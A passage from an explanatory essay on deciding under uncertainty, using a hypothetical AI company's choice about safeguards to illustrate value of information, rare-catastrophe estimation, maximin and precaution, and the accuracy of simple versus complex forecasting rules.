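| 2,000 | 1.5% | Safeguards | 3.1 | 28.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | Safeguards | 0 | 28.5 |

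The study is most valuable where the potential harm is $600 million and the company has no preference between paying for safeguards and going without them. The company would not pay for safeguards against a small harm even if the study flagged a risk, and it would keep them for a harm above about $2.3 billion even if the study flagged nothing. Higher stakes therefore make an analysis more valuable only if it can change the decision.

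The last column of the table stops rising at $28.5 million because, once the company has decided to use safeguards, information can only save it the cost of unnecessary ones. Even at a harm of $10 billion, a better study could capture some of that value if it detected more than about 95% of dangerous systems, assuming it still flagged 20% of safe ones. At 99% detection, it would be worth about $17.8 million.

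Repeating the original study might also work. At a harm of $10 billion, one clear result leaves the risk at 1.3% and two leave it at 0.33%, still just above the cut-off. A third lowers it to 0.08%, and the company can drop the safeguards. The three studies together are worth $10.6 million, but one or two would be worth nothing, so a team that judged them one at a time would never begin. However, the calculation assumes that the studies' errors are independent, and three runs of the same test by the same people would probably miss the same dangers.

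Medicine has a standard version of this reasoning. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cut-offs for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower cut-off, treat immediately above the upper one, and order a test only in between. If the AI team's study costs $5 million and the harm is $1 billion, the cut-offs are about 1.4% and 8.7%. If the harm is $10 billion, they fall to about 0.14% and 0.94%. The study would then be worth its cost for a 0.5% danger, but not for a 5% danger, which is above the upper cut-off.

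### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the safeguards always work. If they prevented only half of the expected harm, the cut-off would double, because the company would pay the same for half the protection. For a harm of $1 billion, the cut-off would be 6%, so a company facing a 5% risk should go without safeguards. By coincidence, the study would still be worth $13.1 million, but for the opposite reason, because a flag would now lead the company to add safeguards that it would otherwise leave out.

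The example also assumes that the cost of the safeguards is known. If they cost $60 million instead of $30 million, the cut-off would again double. This cost is especially hard to estimate when the supposedly safe option has dangers of its own.

The accuracy of the study matters just as much, and it is hard to estimate for a new kind of test with little track record. At a harm of $1 billion, the study is worth $13.1 million if it detects 80% of dangerous systems, $3.4 million if it detects 60%, and nothing if it detects less than about 53%. A team that believed the study detected 80% when it actually detected 50% would drop the safeguards after a clear result and do worse than if it had never run the study. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because the team has misunderstood what the result means.

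### Delay and attention

The price of a study often leaves out the cost of waiting for it. How long a study can take and still be worthwhile depends on what the company does in the meantime. Suppose that the cost of the safeguards and the chance of the $1 billion harm are both spread evenly over a year. If the company keeps the safeguards on during the study, the delay only leaves less of the year in which to use the result, and a 21-week study is still worth about $7.8 million. If the company runs the system without safeguards during the study, a 21-week study is worth nothing, because the extra risk during those weeks cancels the benefit.

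Analysis also takes staff time that could go to other work. Suppose the study would take the team ten weeks, and in that time they could instead run quick checks on five other systems, with each check worth $4 million. The checks would be worth $20 million in total, compared with $13.1 million for the study, so they would be the better choice even if the staff worked for free.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, build both costs into a theory of how people think. In their theory, the best mental strategy for a situation is the one with the highest value of

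expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and attention used.

The formula weighs the benefit of more analysis against what the person could have achieved by spending the same time and attention on later decisions. Speed also matters because the world keeps changing while the person deliberates. The formula favours a more laborious strategy when the improvement in the result outweighs these losses. Sometimes it favours a simple one, and Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011 proof that Simon's satisficing is optimal for certain problems in which gathering information uses up resources.

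People can think for too long as well as too briefly. Lieder and Griffiths also describe experiments in which people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right and earn points for correct answers. The participants gather more evidence before answering than they would under the strategy that earns the most points per second. The dots task is far from an assessment of a dangerous technology, and a wrong answer loses only a few points, so the experiments don't show that regulators or companies over-analyse.

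### The regress problem

Applying the stopping rule itself takes analysis. To find that the study was worth $13.1 million, the team had to estimate how often the study would detect a dangerous system and how often it would flag a safe one. The team could ask how much effort to put into those estimates, then how much to put into answering that question, and so on without end, which is known as the regress problem.

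Knight wrote in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth. But a person may have to deliberate to find out whether it is. Savage considered treating calculation as an act that a person must decide on, but suspected in 1954 that this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

Most economists who have modelled the time and effort that thinking takes stop after the second question. In their models, people choose how hard to think about a problem, but not how hard to think about that choice. In 1977 the economist Leif Johansen defended stopping somewhere, since "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds". The worked example partly supports this. The limit of $28.5 million depends only on the chance of harm, the size of the harm and the cost of the safeguards, so a team offered a $40 million study can reject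 it without asking how accurate it is. The three inputs may be guesses, but a rough limit is often enough to rule out an expensive study.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, instead follows the regress through infinitely many levels and beyond. He models how a person sees all of their options, including every way of refining their own view of them. Such a person must choose the option that seems best to them, so Lipman concludes that economists can assume without contradiction that a person of limited rationality picks the best procedure. This doesn't tell a team with two weeks how to divide its time. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, address that question for computers. Time spent planning how to reason can't be spent carrying out the plan, so they look for the best share to give to each.

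*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* reviews two ways philosophers have tried to avoid the regress by changing what they require of a rational person. One weakens the standards so that people with limited minds can meet them. The other judges an action by the quality of the thinking that led to it. On the second view, a team that followed a sensible procedure acted rationally even if another hour of work would have changed its mind, though someone still has to define a sensible procedure.

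Gigerenzer rejects optimisation under constraints, which includes the cost of searching for information in the problem to be solved, and denies that it is what Simon meant by bounded rationality. As Collins explains in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Rationality for Mortals*, including that cost can make the best answer harder to find, because a person must foresee the costs and benefits of each further search as well as solve the original problem. Gigerenzer instead proposes following a rule that sets when to stop looking, as take-the-best does. But someone who knows several such rules must still choose among them. Feeney (2001), in *Simple heuristics*, argues that in certain cases this choice leads to an endless series of decisions about how to decide, so Gigerenzer's alternative does not fully escape the regress either.

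The objection is strongest as a point about psychology, because people plainly don't do these sums in their heads. It is weaker against an organisation, which can do the arithmetic above in an afternoon. But it is strong again in a large world, where the organisation cannot list everything a study might find. The calculation values a study only for answering a question the team has already asked. If the study might also uncover a kind of harm that nobody had thought of, the team has no probability for that benefit, so the calculation will undervalue the study by an unknown amount.

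### Writing the rule in advance

Lieder and Griffiths have another answer to the regress. They hold that people seldom need to solve the formula for the best strategy when a decision arises, because evolution, learning and childhood development have usually found a good one already. They accept that this process is imperfect, and that people may need simple rules even to choose among simple rules. Their answer also helps little with a new hazard, for which nobody has inherited or learned a strategy.

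An organisation can do some of its analysis in advance. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* recommends this for computers that must act under time pressure. The computer analyses typical problems beforehand, giving more weight to those it expects to meet, and later uses the results to decide how long to deliberate. A hospital or regulator can similarly develop a written rule when it has time and apply it in urgent cases.

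Suppose each separate study of an AI system gains the company $13.1 million and costs $6 million, for a net gain of $7.1 million. A checklist is less accurate and gains $10 million per system, but it costs $0.1 million to use, for a net gain of $9.9 million. Developing and testing the checklist costs a further $20 million once. For a single system, the study is better, because the checklist would lose the company $10.1 million. Over seven systems the two are almost equal, and from the eighth onwards the checklist yields the larger net gain. The company might therefore be right to choose the less accurate checklist even if it could afford a full study every time.

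The company could also write down two cut-offs, as in the medical example. For a harm of $1 billion and a $5 million study, staff would release a system without safeguards if its risk was below 1.4%, use safeguards if the risk was above 8.7%, and order a study only if it was in between. They would need a rough estimate of each system's risk, but they wouldn't have to work out the value of a study each time.

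The saving depends on later cases resembling those the company wrote the rule for. If new systems could cause $10 billion of harm and the company kept the old cut-offs, its staff would add no safeguards and do no study before releasing a system with a 1% risk of causing that harm. They would save $30 million but accept an expected loss of $100 million, and would repeat the mistake with every similar system until someone revised the rule.

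## What changes when losses are rare and catastrophic

The cut-off *C*/*H* is easy to apply once someone has estimated the probability of harm. That probability is hard to estimate for a disaster that has never happened, because past cases provide little information about it and the chance of a mistake in the calculation may be greater than the chance of the disaster. Some decision theorists therefore propose ways of choosing that don't use probabilities.

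### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails in any year with probability *p*, independently of other years. The chance that it runs for *n* years without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* years without a failure, an engineer can therefore exclude, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 patients without complications.

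Confirming with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 10,000 a year takes about 30,000 years of operation without a failure, for example 100 identical systems running for 300 years each. Reaching 99% confidence takes 46,000 years, based on a table in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* that does the same calculation for safety devices that act on demand. If the true rate is exactly one in 10,000, the chance of getting through the 30,000 years without a failure is only 5%, so the test would nearly always end in the accident that the testers hoped to rule out.

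Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied this reasoning to aircraft, where a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. The requirement is reasonable, because it still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of such a failure within 30 years. Confirming it would take three billion hours without a failure, roughly 30 times what the whole fleet flies in its lifetime. They also calculated that an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen *t* hours without a failure should expect a 50% chance of another *t* hours without one.

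These limits apply to both rules and models. If 300 systems have passed a checklist and none caused harm, up to 1% of the systems that pass could still be dangerous. If a model estimates the risk at 0.01%, the same 300 cases cannot rule out another model's estimate of 0.5%.

Engineers often avoid testing a whole system by estimating how often each part fails and combining the results. Littlewood and Strigini object that this calculation leaves out design mistakes because it assumes the parts interact as the designer intended. It also tends to assume that backups fail independently. In experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Rules of good engineering practice are also a weak substitute for testing. Eighteen years after the first article, Littlewood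 and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that there was still little hard evidence of how far the recommended practices reduce failures.

### Getting more from limited evidence

The rule of three uses only the record of past events, but other evidence is often available. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients given it had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8%, although the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior belief with an average risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their upper limit is 0.11% and their best estimate is 0.022%, about a seventh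 of the old agent's rate.

The record is poor evidence that the new agent is safer, because even at the old rate there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. The estimate falls so far mainly because the prior puts most of its weight on risks close to zero. Littlewood and Strigini found the same dependence on the prior in software. An engineer who tests a program for 1,000 hours without a failure can conclude that it will probably run for a million only if they already believed something close to that.

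Winkler and colleagues have a better argument against relying on the upper limit alone. A cautious estimate can lead people to understate a risk when they use it in another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three allows a false-positive rate of up to 1 in 4,300, and with that rate the baby had only about a 2% chance of having the disorder. With Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, the chance was about 5%.

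Prior evidence can reduce the test driving needed to show that self-driving cars are safe. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the conventional calculation requires 275 million miles without a death, which by the rule of three supports a claim of fewer than about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. A Bayesian method that makes only cautious use of prior beliefs requires 69 million. In an example with 43 deaths, however, the Bayesian method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods. A company can also put a few cars on the road first and add more as safe miles accumulate, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes as a way to contain the risk early. This policy works because one crash kills few people and the company can stop afterward, so it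 offers no protection when the first failure is catastrophic.

Another approach is to measure how close each test came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a language model would give a harmful response, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical, to each of several hundred queries. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has a small probability of getting a harmful response. The highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so they fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. By the rule of three, 900 harmless answers would have ruled out only failure rates above 0.33%, or about 300 failures in 90,000 queries.

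The method works only if testers know what kind of failure to look for and can see it approaching. It also assumes that real users send the same sort of queries as the testers. Across a wider set of forecasts of the single most dangerous query, it was too optimistic 34% of the time. It is still the most useful of these approaches for a new technology, because its evidence comes from the system itself and it doesn't need a long record of similar systems.

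### When the largest losses dominate the average

Losses are heavy-tailed when extreme ones are frequent enough to dominate the average. The table describes an invented hazard that causes one loss a year, of at most $1 trillion. Each tenfold increase in size makes a loss at least that large one-fifth as likely.

| Loss | Chance in a year | Contribution to expected yearly loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
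| $1 million | 80% | 0.8 |
| $10 million | 16% | 1.6 |
| $100 million | 3.2% | 3.2 |
| $1 billion | 0.64% | 6.4 |
| $10 billion | 0.128% | 12.8 |
| $100 billion | 0.0256% | 25.6 |
| $1 trillion | 0.0064% | 64.0 |

The expected loss is $114 million a year, and more than half of it comes from an event that happens about once in 16,000 years. In 45% of centuries, no loss exceeds $100 million. Averaging the losses from such a century would give an estimate of about $6 million a year, a twentieth of the true figure.

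Average accuracy is therefore the wrong way to score these forecasts. A forecaster who predicts every year that the loss will stay below $1 billion is right in 99.2% of years but ignores 95% of the expected loss. Simple rules beat regressions on average in the contests described earlier, but those results can't show which method is safer for a hazard like this one.

The expected loss depends as much on the ceiling as on the probabilities. If the ceiling rises to $10 trillion and the pattern continues, the expected loss doubles to about $230 million, and with no ceiling it is infinite. If each tenfold increase in the loss instead cut its chance to a twentieth, each row would add half as much as the one above it, and the total would level off at about $2 million.

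In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the structure of a climate model can produce a heavy tail even if the underlying process has none. Suppose future warming follows a bell curve of unknown width. A limited set of observations always leaves some chance that the curve is much wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a new curve with heavier tails than a bell curve, and more data shrink those tails without removing them.

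Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that losing a dollar hurts people more the poorer they are, and that this harm grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. As outcomes get worse, the harm then grows faster than the probability falls. The expected benefit of saving one more unit of consumption for the future is therefore infinite, so society should be willing to give up almost anything today to secure it. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem, and when it holds, ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no finite answer.

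William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. The probability distribution must have a sufficiently heavy tail, and the harm must grow without bound. If analysts assume that consumption can't fall below some minimum, or that even extinction is only finitely bad, the expected loss becomes finite. Nordhaus agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

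Nordhaus is right about the infinite expected loss, but a finite estimate can still be unreliable. In the invented example, an analyst who sets the ceiling at $1 trillion and one who sets it at $10 trillion get expected losses that differ by a factor of two, and a century of data is very unlikely to show which is right. Readers of a risk model can at least see where its builder put the ceiling, a judgement that usually goes unstated in a simple rule.

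### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A report that puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion assumes that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a reader should also allow for a flaw. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

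Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Making the report's calculation more precise would barely change that total. The correction matters far less for ordinary risks. It would change a reported risk of 10% by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

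Known errors in medicine and physics help us judge whether one in a thousand is a fair guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all checked as closely as the best ones do, and retraction catches only the most glaring errors. In hospitals, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong, even though such mistakes can kill. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

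Ord and colleagues' main example is the fear that particle accelerators could destroy the Earth. One safety argument for an American accelerator took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to bound. The argument did have a gap, which two researchers found and repaired after the machine had been running for five years. For the larger accelerator near Geneva, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support such a number by itself.

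The weak point of the formula is the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. If that chance is one in a million in the example, instead of one in a thousand, the total risk falls to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues therefore also work backwards from a tolerable risk. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the Geneva experiments, and the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people. If the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 0.15%. Physicists can then ask whether they have any reason to believe it is that low.

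A second argument helps if it would still hold with the first one flawed. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But people trained in the same field can make the same mistake, as separate teams of programmers do.

A simple rule involves fewer calculations, so there are fewer chances for arithmetic mistakes. At the same error rate per step, a three-step checklist would have a 0.03% chance of error instead of 0.3%. But a simple rule is no better at preventing omissions, which is the kind of mistake the Castle Bravo designers made. A shorter rule could have left out the same thing just as easily.

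### Choosing without probabilities

If the probabilities are this unreliable, a decision maker could try to do without them. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule now known as maximin. Savage suggested comparing regrets instead. An option's regret in a situation is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that situation. Under minimax regret, the decision maker chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

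Suppose the AI team's company would earn $130 million from releasing its new system. Safeguards would cost $30 million and, if the system is dangerous, would cut the harm from $1 billion to $150 million. Figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

| | System is safe | System is dangerous | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the system back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 130 |
| Release with safeguards | 100 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
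| Release without safeguards | 130 | −870 | −870 | 870 |

Maximin favours holding the system back, because every other option could lose money. Minimax regret favours releasing it with safeguards, because holding back a safe system would forgo $130 million. If the harm were ten times as large, releasing it with safeguards could lose $1.4 billion, and both rules would favour holding it back.

Both rules can lead to odd choices. Under maximin, the company would hold the system back even if releasing a safe one were worth $100 billion and the losses from a dangerous one stayed the same. Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the company's choice even if it rejects that option. Suppose the company could also hold the system back and spend $60 million on a defensive tool, which would earn $180 million only if such systems proved dangerous. This option has a largest regret of $190 million,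 so the company would reject it. But the tool's $120 million profit in the dangerous case raises the largest regret of release with safeguards to $170 million, so the company would now hold the system back without building the tool.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only when decision makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face alternatives whose worst outcomes they cannot accept. He took these conditions from John Rawls and added that the feared outcomes must be realistic. The company in the table doesn't meet these conditions, because it wants the $130 million and can survive a $50 million loss. A government facing a plausible threat to everyone's lives comes closer, although it may care greatly about the gains if the technology could also cure diseases.

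Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed a method called robust decision making. Analysts run a model many times, often thousands, under different assumptions and look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of the runs. They then identify the conditions in which the policy fails and try to improve it.

The company could try a small version with nine combinations, pairing three probabilities of harm (0.1%, 1% and 10%) with three sizes of harm without safeguards ($100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion). Release without safeguards has the highest expected payoff in six combinations, but in its worst case it does $870 million worse than holding back. Release with safeguards always comes within $50 million of the best option. Its expected payoff is negative only when the probability is 10% and the harm is $10 billion, so the company might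 release with safeguards and plan to withdraw the system if early evidence points to that combination.

This method keeps much of what we can learn from a model while relying less on its probabilities. But someone still has to choose the range of assumptions. If the harm could reach $100 billion and no run includes a loss that large, the policy will look safer than it is.

### Precaution and the dangers of inaction

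In its strong form, the precautionary principle forbids any action suspected of causing severe harm until scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) limit the principle to ruin, meaning harm that is both irreversible and able to spread through a whole system. They would apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to the risk of a local nuclear accident, but precaution to genetically modified crops, which they argue can spread uncontrollably.

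Their main argument is that a small risk of ruin adds up when people keep taking it. People who accept a one-in-10,000 risk once will accept it again for the same reasons. The chance of ruin reaches 63% after 10,000 repetitions and 95% after 30,000. The argument is sound for a risk that people keep taking at the same level, but it doesn't show that a single exposure is intolerable. It also doesn't apply to a risk that falls as people learn. If the risk starts at one in 10,000 and halves each time, the total chance of ruin never exceeds one in 5,000.

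Taleb and colleagues also connect precaution with equal weighting. An error in a model that favoured one fund won't ruin an investor who divides money equally among many. They warn that equal division works best when the funds do not fall together. Dividing exposure to a harm that spreads can make things worse, because ten independent sources that each have a 0.1% chance of starting a global disaster give a total chance of about 1%.

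The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option when inaction is also dangerous. Banning a new crop may prevent ecological damage but prolong malnutrition, so the principle rules out both the crop and the ban. Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. Malnutrition, however terrible, doesn't threaten everyone, and governments have other remedies, such as adding vitamins to food. They also prefer removing a dangerous activity to adding a new intervention, which could create new risks.

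The precautionary principle works only when just one of the options risks ruin. Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as an infinite loss, so any real chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. If acting and not acting both carry some chance of ruin, both have an infinite expected loss and the principle can't rank them. Choosing the option with the lower chance of ruin would solve the problem, but that requires the probabilities that the principle was meant to make unnecessary.

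Sunstein's objection has less force against maximin and minimax regret, which compare options and so always select at least one. Their answers depend on whether the payoffs include losses from inaction. If holding the system back would, in the dangerous case, leave hospitals and banks open to $900 million in losses through attacks from a rival's similar system, the first row's worst payoff becomes −900. Maximin then selects release with safeguards.

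### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Another objection is that anyone who imagines a large enough loss can control the decision, however improbable the loss is. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and the *C*/*H* cut-off is vulnerable to it. If safeguards cost $30 million and someone claims the harm would be $100 trillion, any probability above three in ten million justifies the safeguards.

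Ord and colleagues have a good answer for many imaginary disasters. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out because neither has a mechanism. This answer does not cover a danger with a plausible mechanism and a very small probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities of disaster that people claim for it are far from tiny. The claimed probabilities may be that high, but they rest on expert judgement, and there is no record to check them against.

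A regulator could instead ignore every risk below a fixed level, such as one in a million. This would stop the mugging, but a thousand projects, each just under the limit, could together carry a risk of nearly one in a thousand. The regulator would have to apply the limit to their combined risk, which would require a rough estimate for each project.

### What a rule needs when a miss is catastrophic

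For other risks, good results on new cases can be enough to justify trusting a simple rule, even if nobody knows why it works. For rare, catastrophic losses, we need a reason to believe that the cases the rule clears are safe. The AI team's checklist clears a system that fails to break into the test network if it also fails to beat its predecessor, or if outsiders can't remove its safeguards. The earlier cut-off for a $10 billion harm was a 0.3% chance, and it would take about 1,000 cleared systems without a disaster to confirm from the record alone that their risk is below that.

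The safeguards exit may be justified, because safeguards that hold would block the harm, provided that the testers tried hard enough to break them. Failing to outperform the previous system is much weaker evidence of safety. It shows that the new system is no more dangerous than the old one, but the evidence that the old one is safe may be only a few months without an incident. The team should either establish separately that the old system is safe or remove the exit that relies on this comparison.

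The rule also needs to cover missing information. If the network test breaks down halfway, the team should treat the system as dangerous, as long as doing so is itself safe. With an ordinary checklist, the team could move on to the next question. The team should also decide in advance what evidence, short of a disaster, would count against the rule. Ord and colleagues suggest comparing a risk estimate's predictions for smaller, more common accidents with the accidents that happen. If systems that the checklist cleared keep having minor break-ins, the company has grounds to withdraw the checklist. A lack of minor break-ins is weaker evidence in its favor, because a catastrophe may have a different cause.

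## Simple and complex methods in scored forecasts

Researchers usually learn the outcome of an everyday forecast within days or years, so they can fix several methods in advance and count the errors of each. They have done this for students' grades, share portfolios, supermarket sales and the abilities of AI systems. Simple methods won many of the early contests, often by small margins. Complex methods won the largest recent ones, although most complex entries lost.

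### Equal weights and single cues

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the American psychologist Robyn Dawes compared human judges, equal weighting and regression, and found that forecasters could often do without estimated weights. The figures in the table are correlations between forecasts and outcomes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Forecast | Cases and cues | Human judges | Equal weighting | Regression, new cases |
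|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients, 11 cues | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades in Illinois | 90 students, 10 cues | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings in Oregon | 111 students, 3 cues | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weighting predicted better than the judges in every comparison and better than regression in two. Dawes lists a third win over regression, but it uses the same 90 Illinois students as one of the other two, counted again because two groups of judges predicted their grades. Regression did better than equal weighting in the data set with 78 patients per cue. Dawes advised having at least 15 to 20 cases per cue before preferring estimated weights to equal ones, and the Illinois data had nine.

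Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that these early tests were slightly unfair, because regression was tested on held-back cases and equal weighting was not. This probably made little difference, since equal weighting has hardly anything to fit apart from the direction of each cue.

Dawes and a colleague found that even random weights did at least as well as the judges on average. They drew 10,000 sets of weights for each problem, fixing only the sign of each weight. This works because different weights often produce nearly the same ranking. For example, if *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated cues on the same scale, the formulas *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.8.

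The judges' expertise was in knowing which cues to look at. In a study Dawes cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival.

Two critics objected that a correlation doesn't account for the harm done by different mistakes, such as treating a psychotic patient as neurotic. Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best of several candidates, so a good ranking is enough. That is true for a university with a fixed number of places, but the AI team has to decide whether one system is too dangerous to release, and it could rank ten systems perfectly without knowing whether any of them is.

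In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein ran a fairer comparison by testing each method on cases that had not been used to fit it. They used 20 data sets, half of them from a regression textbook. Each task was to judge which of two things scored higher on some measure, such as which of two Chicago high schools had more dropouts. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report the average results.

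| Method | Cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weighting | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression had the best fit but lost nine points on new cases, while the other methods each lost four. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would finish 5 to 10 points behind regression. Minimalist, which is take-the-best with the cues in random order, used the fewest cues and came last, so using little information was not enough to predict well. Take-the-best beat Minimalist by six points because it checked the most valid cues first.

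The lead over ordinary regression was only three points. Parpart and colleagues later showed that regression with the right amount of shrinkage does better on the same 20 data sets.

### More flexible opponents

Regression can only add up cues, so comparing a simple rule with it is a limited test. *Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) compared take-the-best with four methods that can represent more complicated patterns. Each method had to pick the larger of two German cities, using nine cues for each of 83 cities. Two of the four judged a new pair of cities by its resemblance to stored pairs. The others were a small neural network and C4.5, a program that builds decision trees.

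Take-the-best outperformed the other methods when they were all trained on few of the pairs, and did almost as well as the others when they were trained on most or all of them. Chater and colleagues concluded that the city task barely distinguishes between good methods, and that take-the-best's success there is no strong reason to prefer it. They also cited simulations by Persson and Juslin in which ridge regression and a method based on stored examples both beat take-the-best when data were scarce, the condition in which a simple rule should have its greatest advantage.

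Chater and colleagues' design favoured the flexible methods in two ways. They scored every method on all 6,806 ordered pairs of cities, including those it had trained on, so a method could gain points by memorising. They also tuned one of the resemblance methods by trying many settings and keeping the one with the highest test score. When the training set included every pair, the scores measured only how well each method fitted data it had already seen, yet take-the-best stayed surprisingly close to the flexible methods. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Fast and frugal forecasting*, report that in later tests by Henry Brighton, take-the-best was at least as accurate as neural networks, resemblance methods and decision trees.

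Small contests can also make simple rules look better than they are. For Wimbledon in 2003, researchers ranked the contestants by name recognition among German amateur players, who had heard of about half of them. This ranking correctly predicted 72% of the 127 matches, against 69% for the tournament's expert seeding, a lead of about four matches. When other researchers repeated the test in 2005, amateurs' name recognition predicted 68% of matches and the seeding 70%. For the first round of the 2004 European football championship, the average expert beat a forecast based on which teams lay people recognised. These results support the claim that name recognition can come close to expert rankings with very little effort, but they don't establish that it is better.

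### Dividing money equally

The 1/*N* rule divides an investor's money equally among *N* assets, so it needs no estimates of their returns or risks. The standard alternative, mean-variance optimisation, looks for the portfolio with the best trade-off between expected return and risk. It needs *N* expected returns, *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1)/2 covariances, which measure how the assets move together. The total is 350 quantities for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50.

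DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 versions of portfolio optimisation on seven data sets, including versions meant to reduce estimation error. None was consistently better on new data than 1/N, which divides money equally among the assets, in return relative to risk, value to a cautious investor, or the amount of trading required. Separately, they estimated from US stock market data that basic optimisation needs about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. These estimates come from mathematical analysis and simulation, and they assume that the market's statistical properties stay the same throughout.

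Expected returns are especially hard to estimate. Suppose a share's yearly return has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. After five years of data, the standard error of the estimated average is 20/√5, or about 9 points, which would hide nearly any real difference between two shares. After 250 years, it is still about 1.3 points.

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) argue in *In Defense of Optimization* that researchers made optimisation look weak by estimating expected returns from a short, moving window of recent data, which often gives implausible values. They found that optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones when the inputs came from longer samples, or even when the inputs were naive. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) repeated the argument in a short article with the same title, attributing the problem to the use of five-year returns as forecasts. Two of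 them work for State Street, the financial company that published the article, so they have some interest in the answer.

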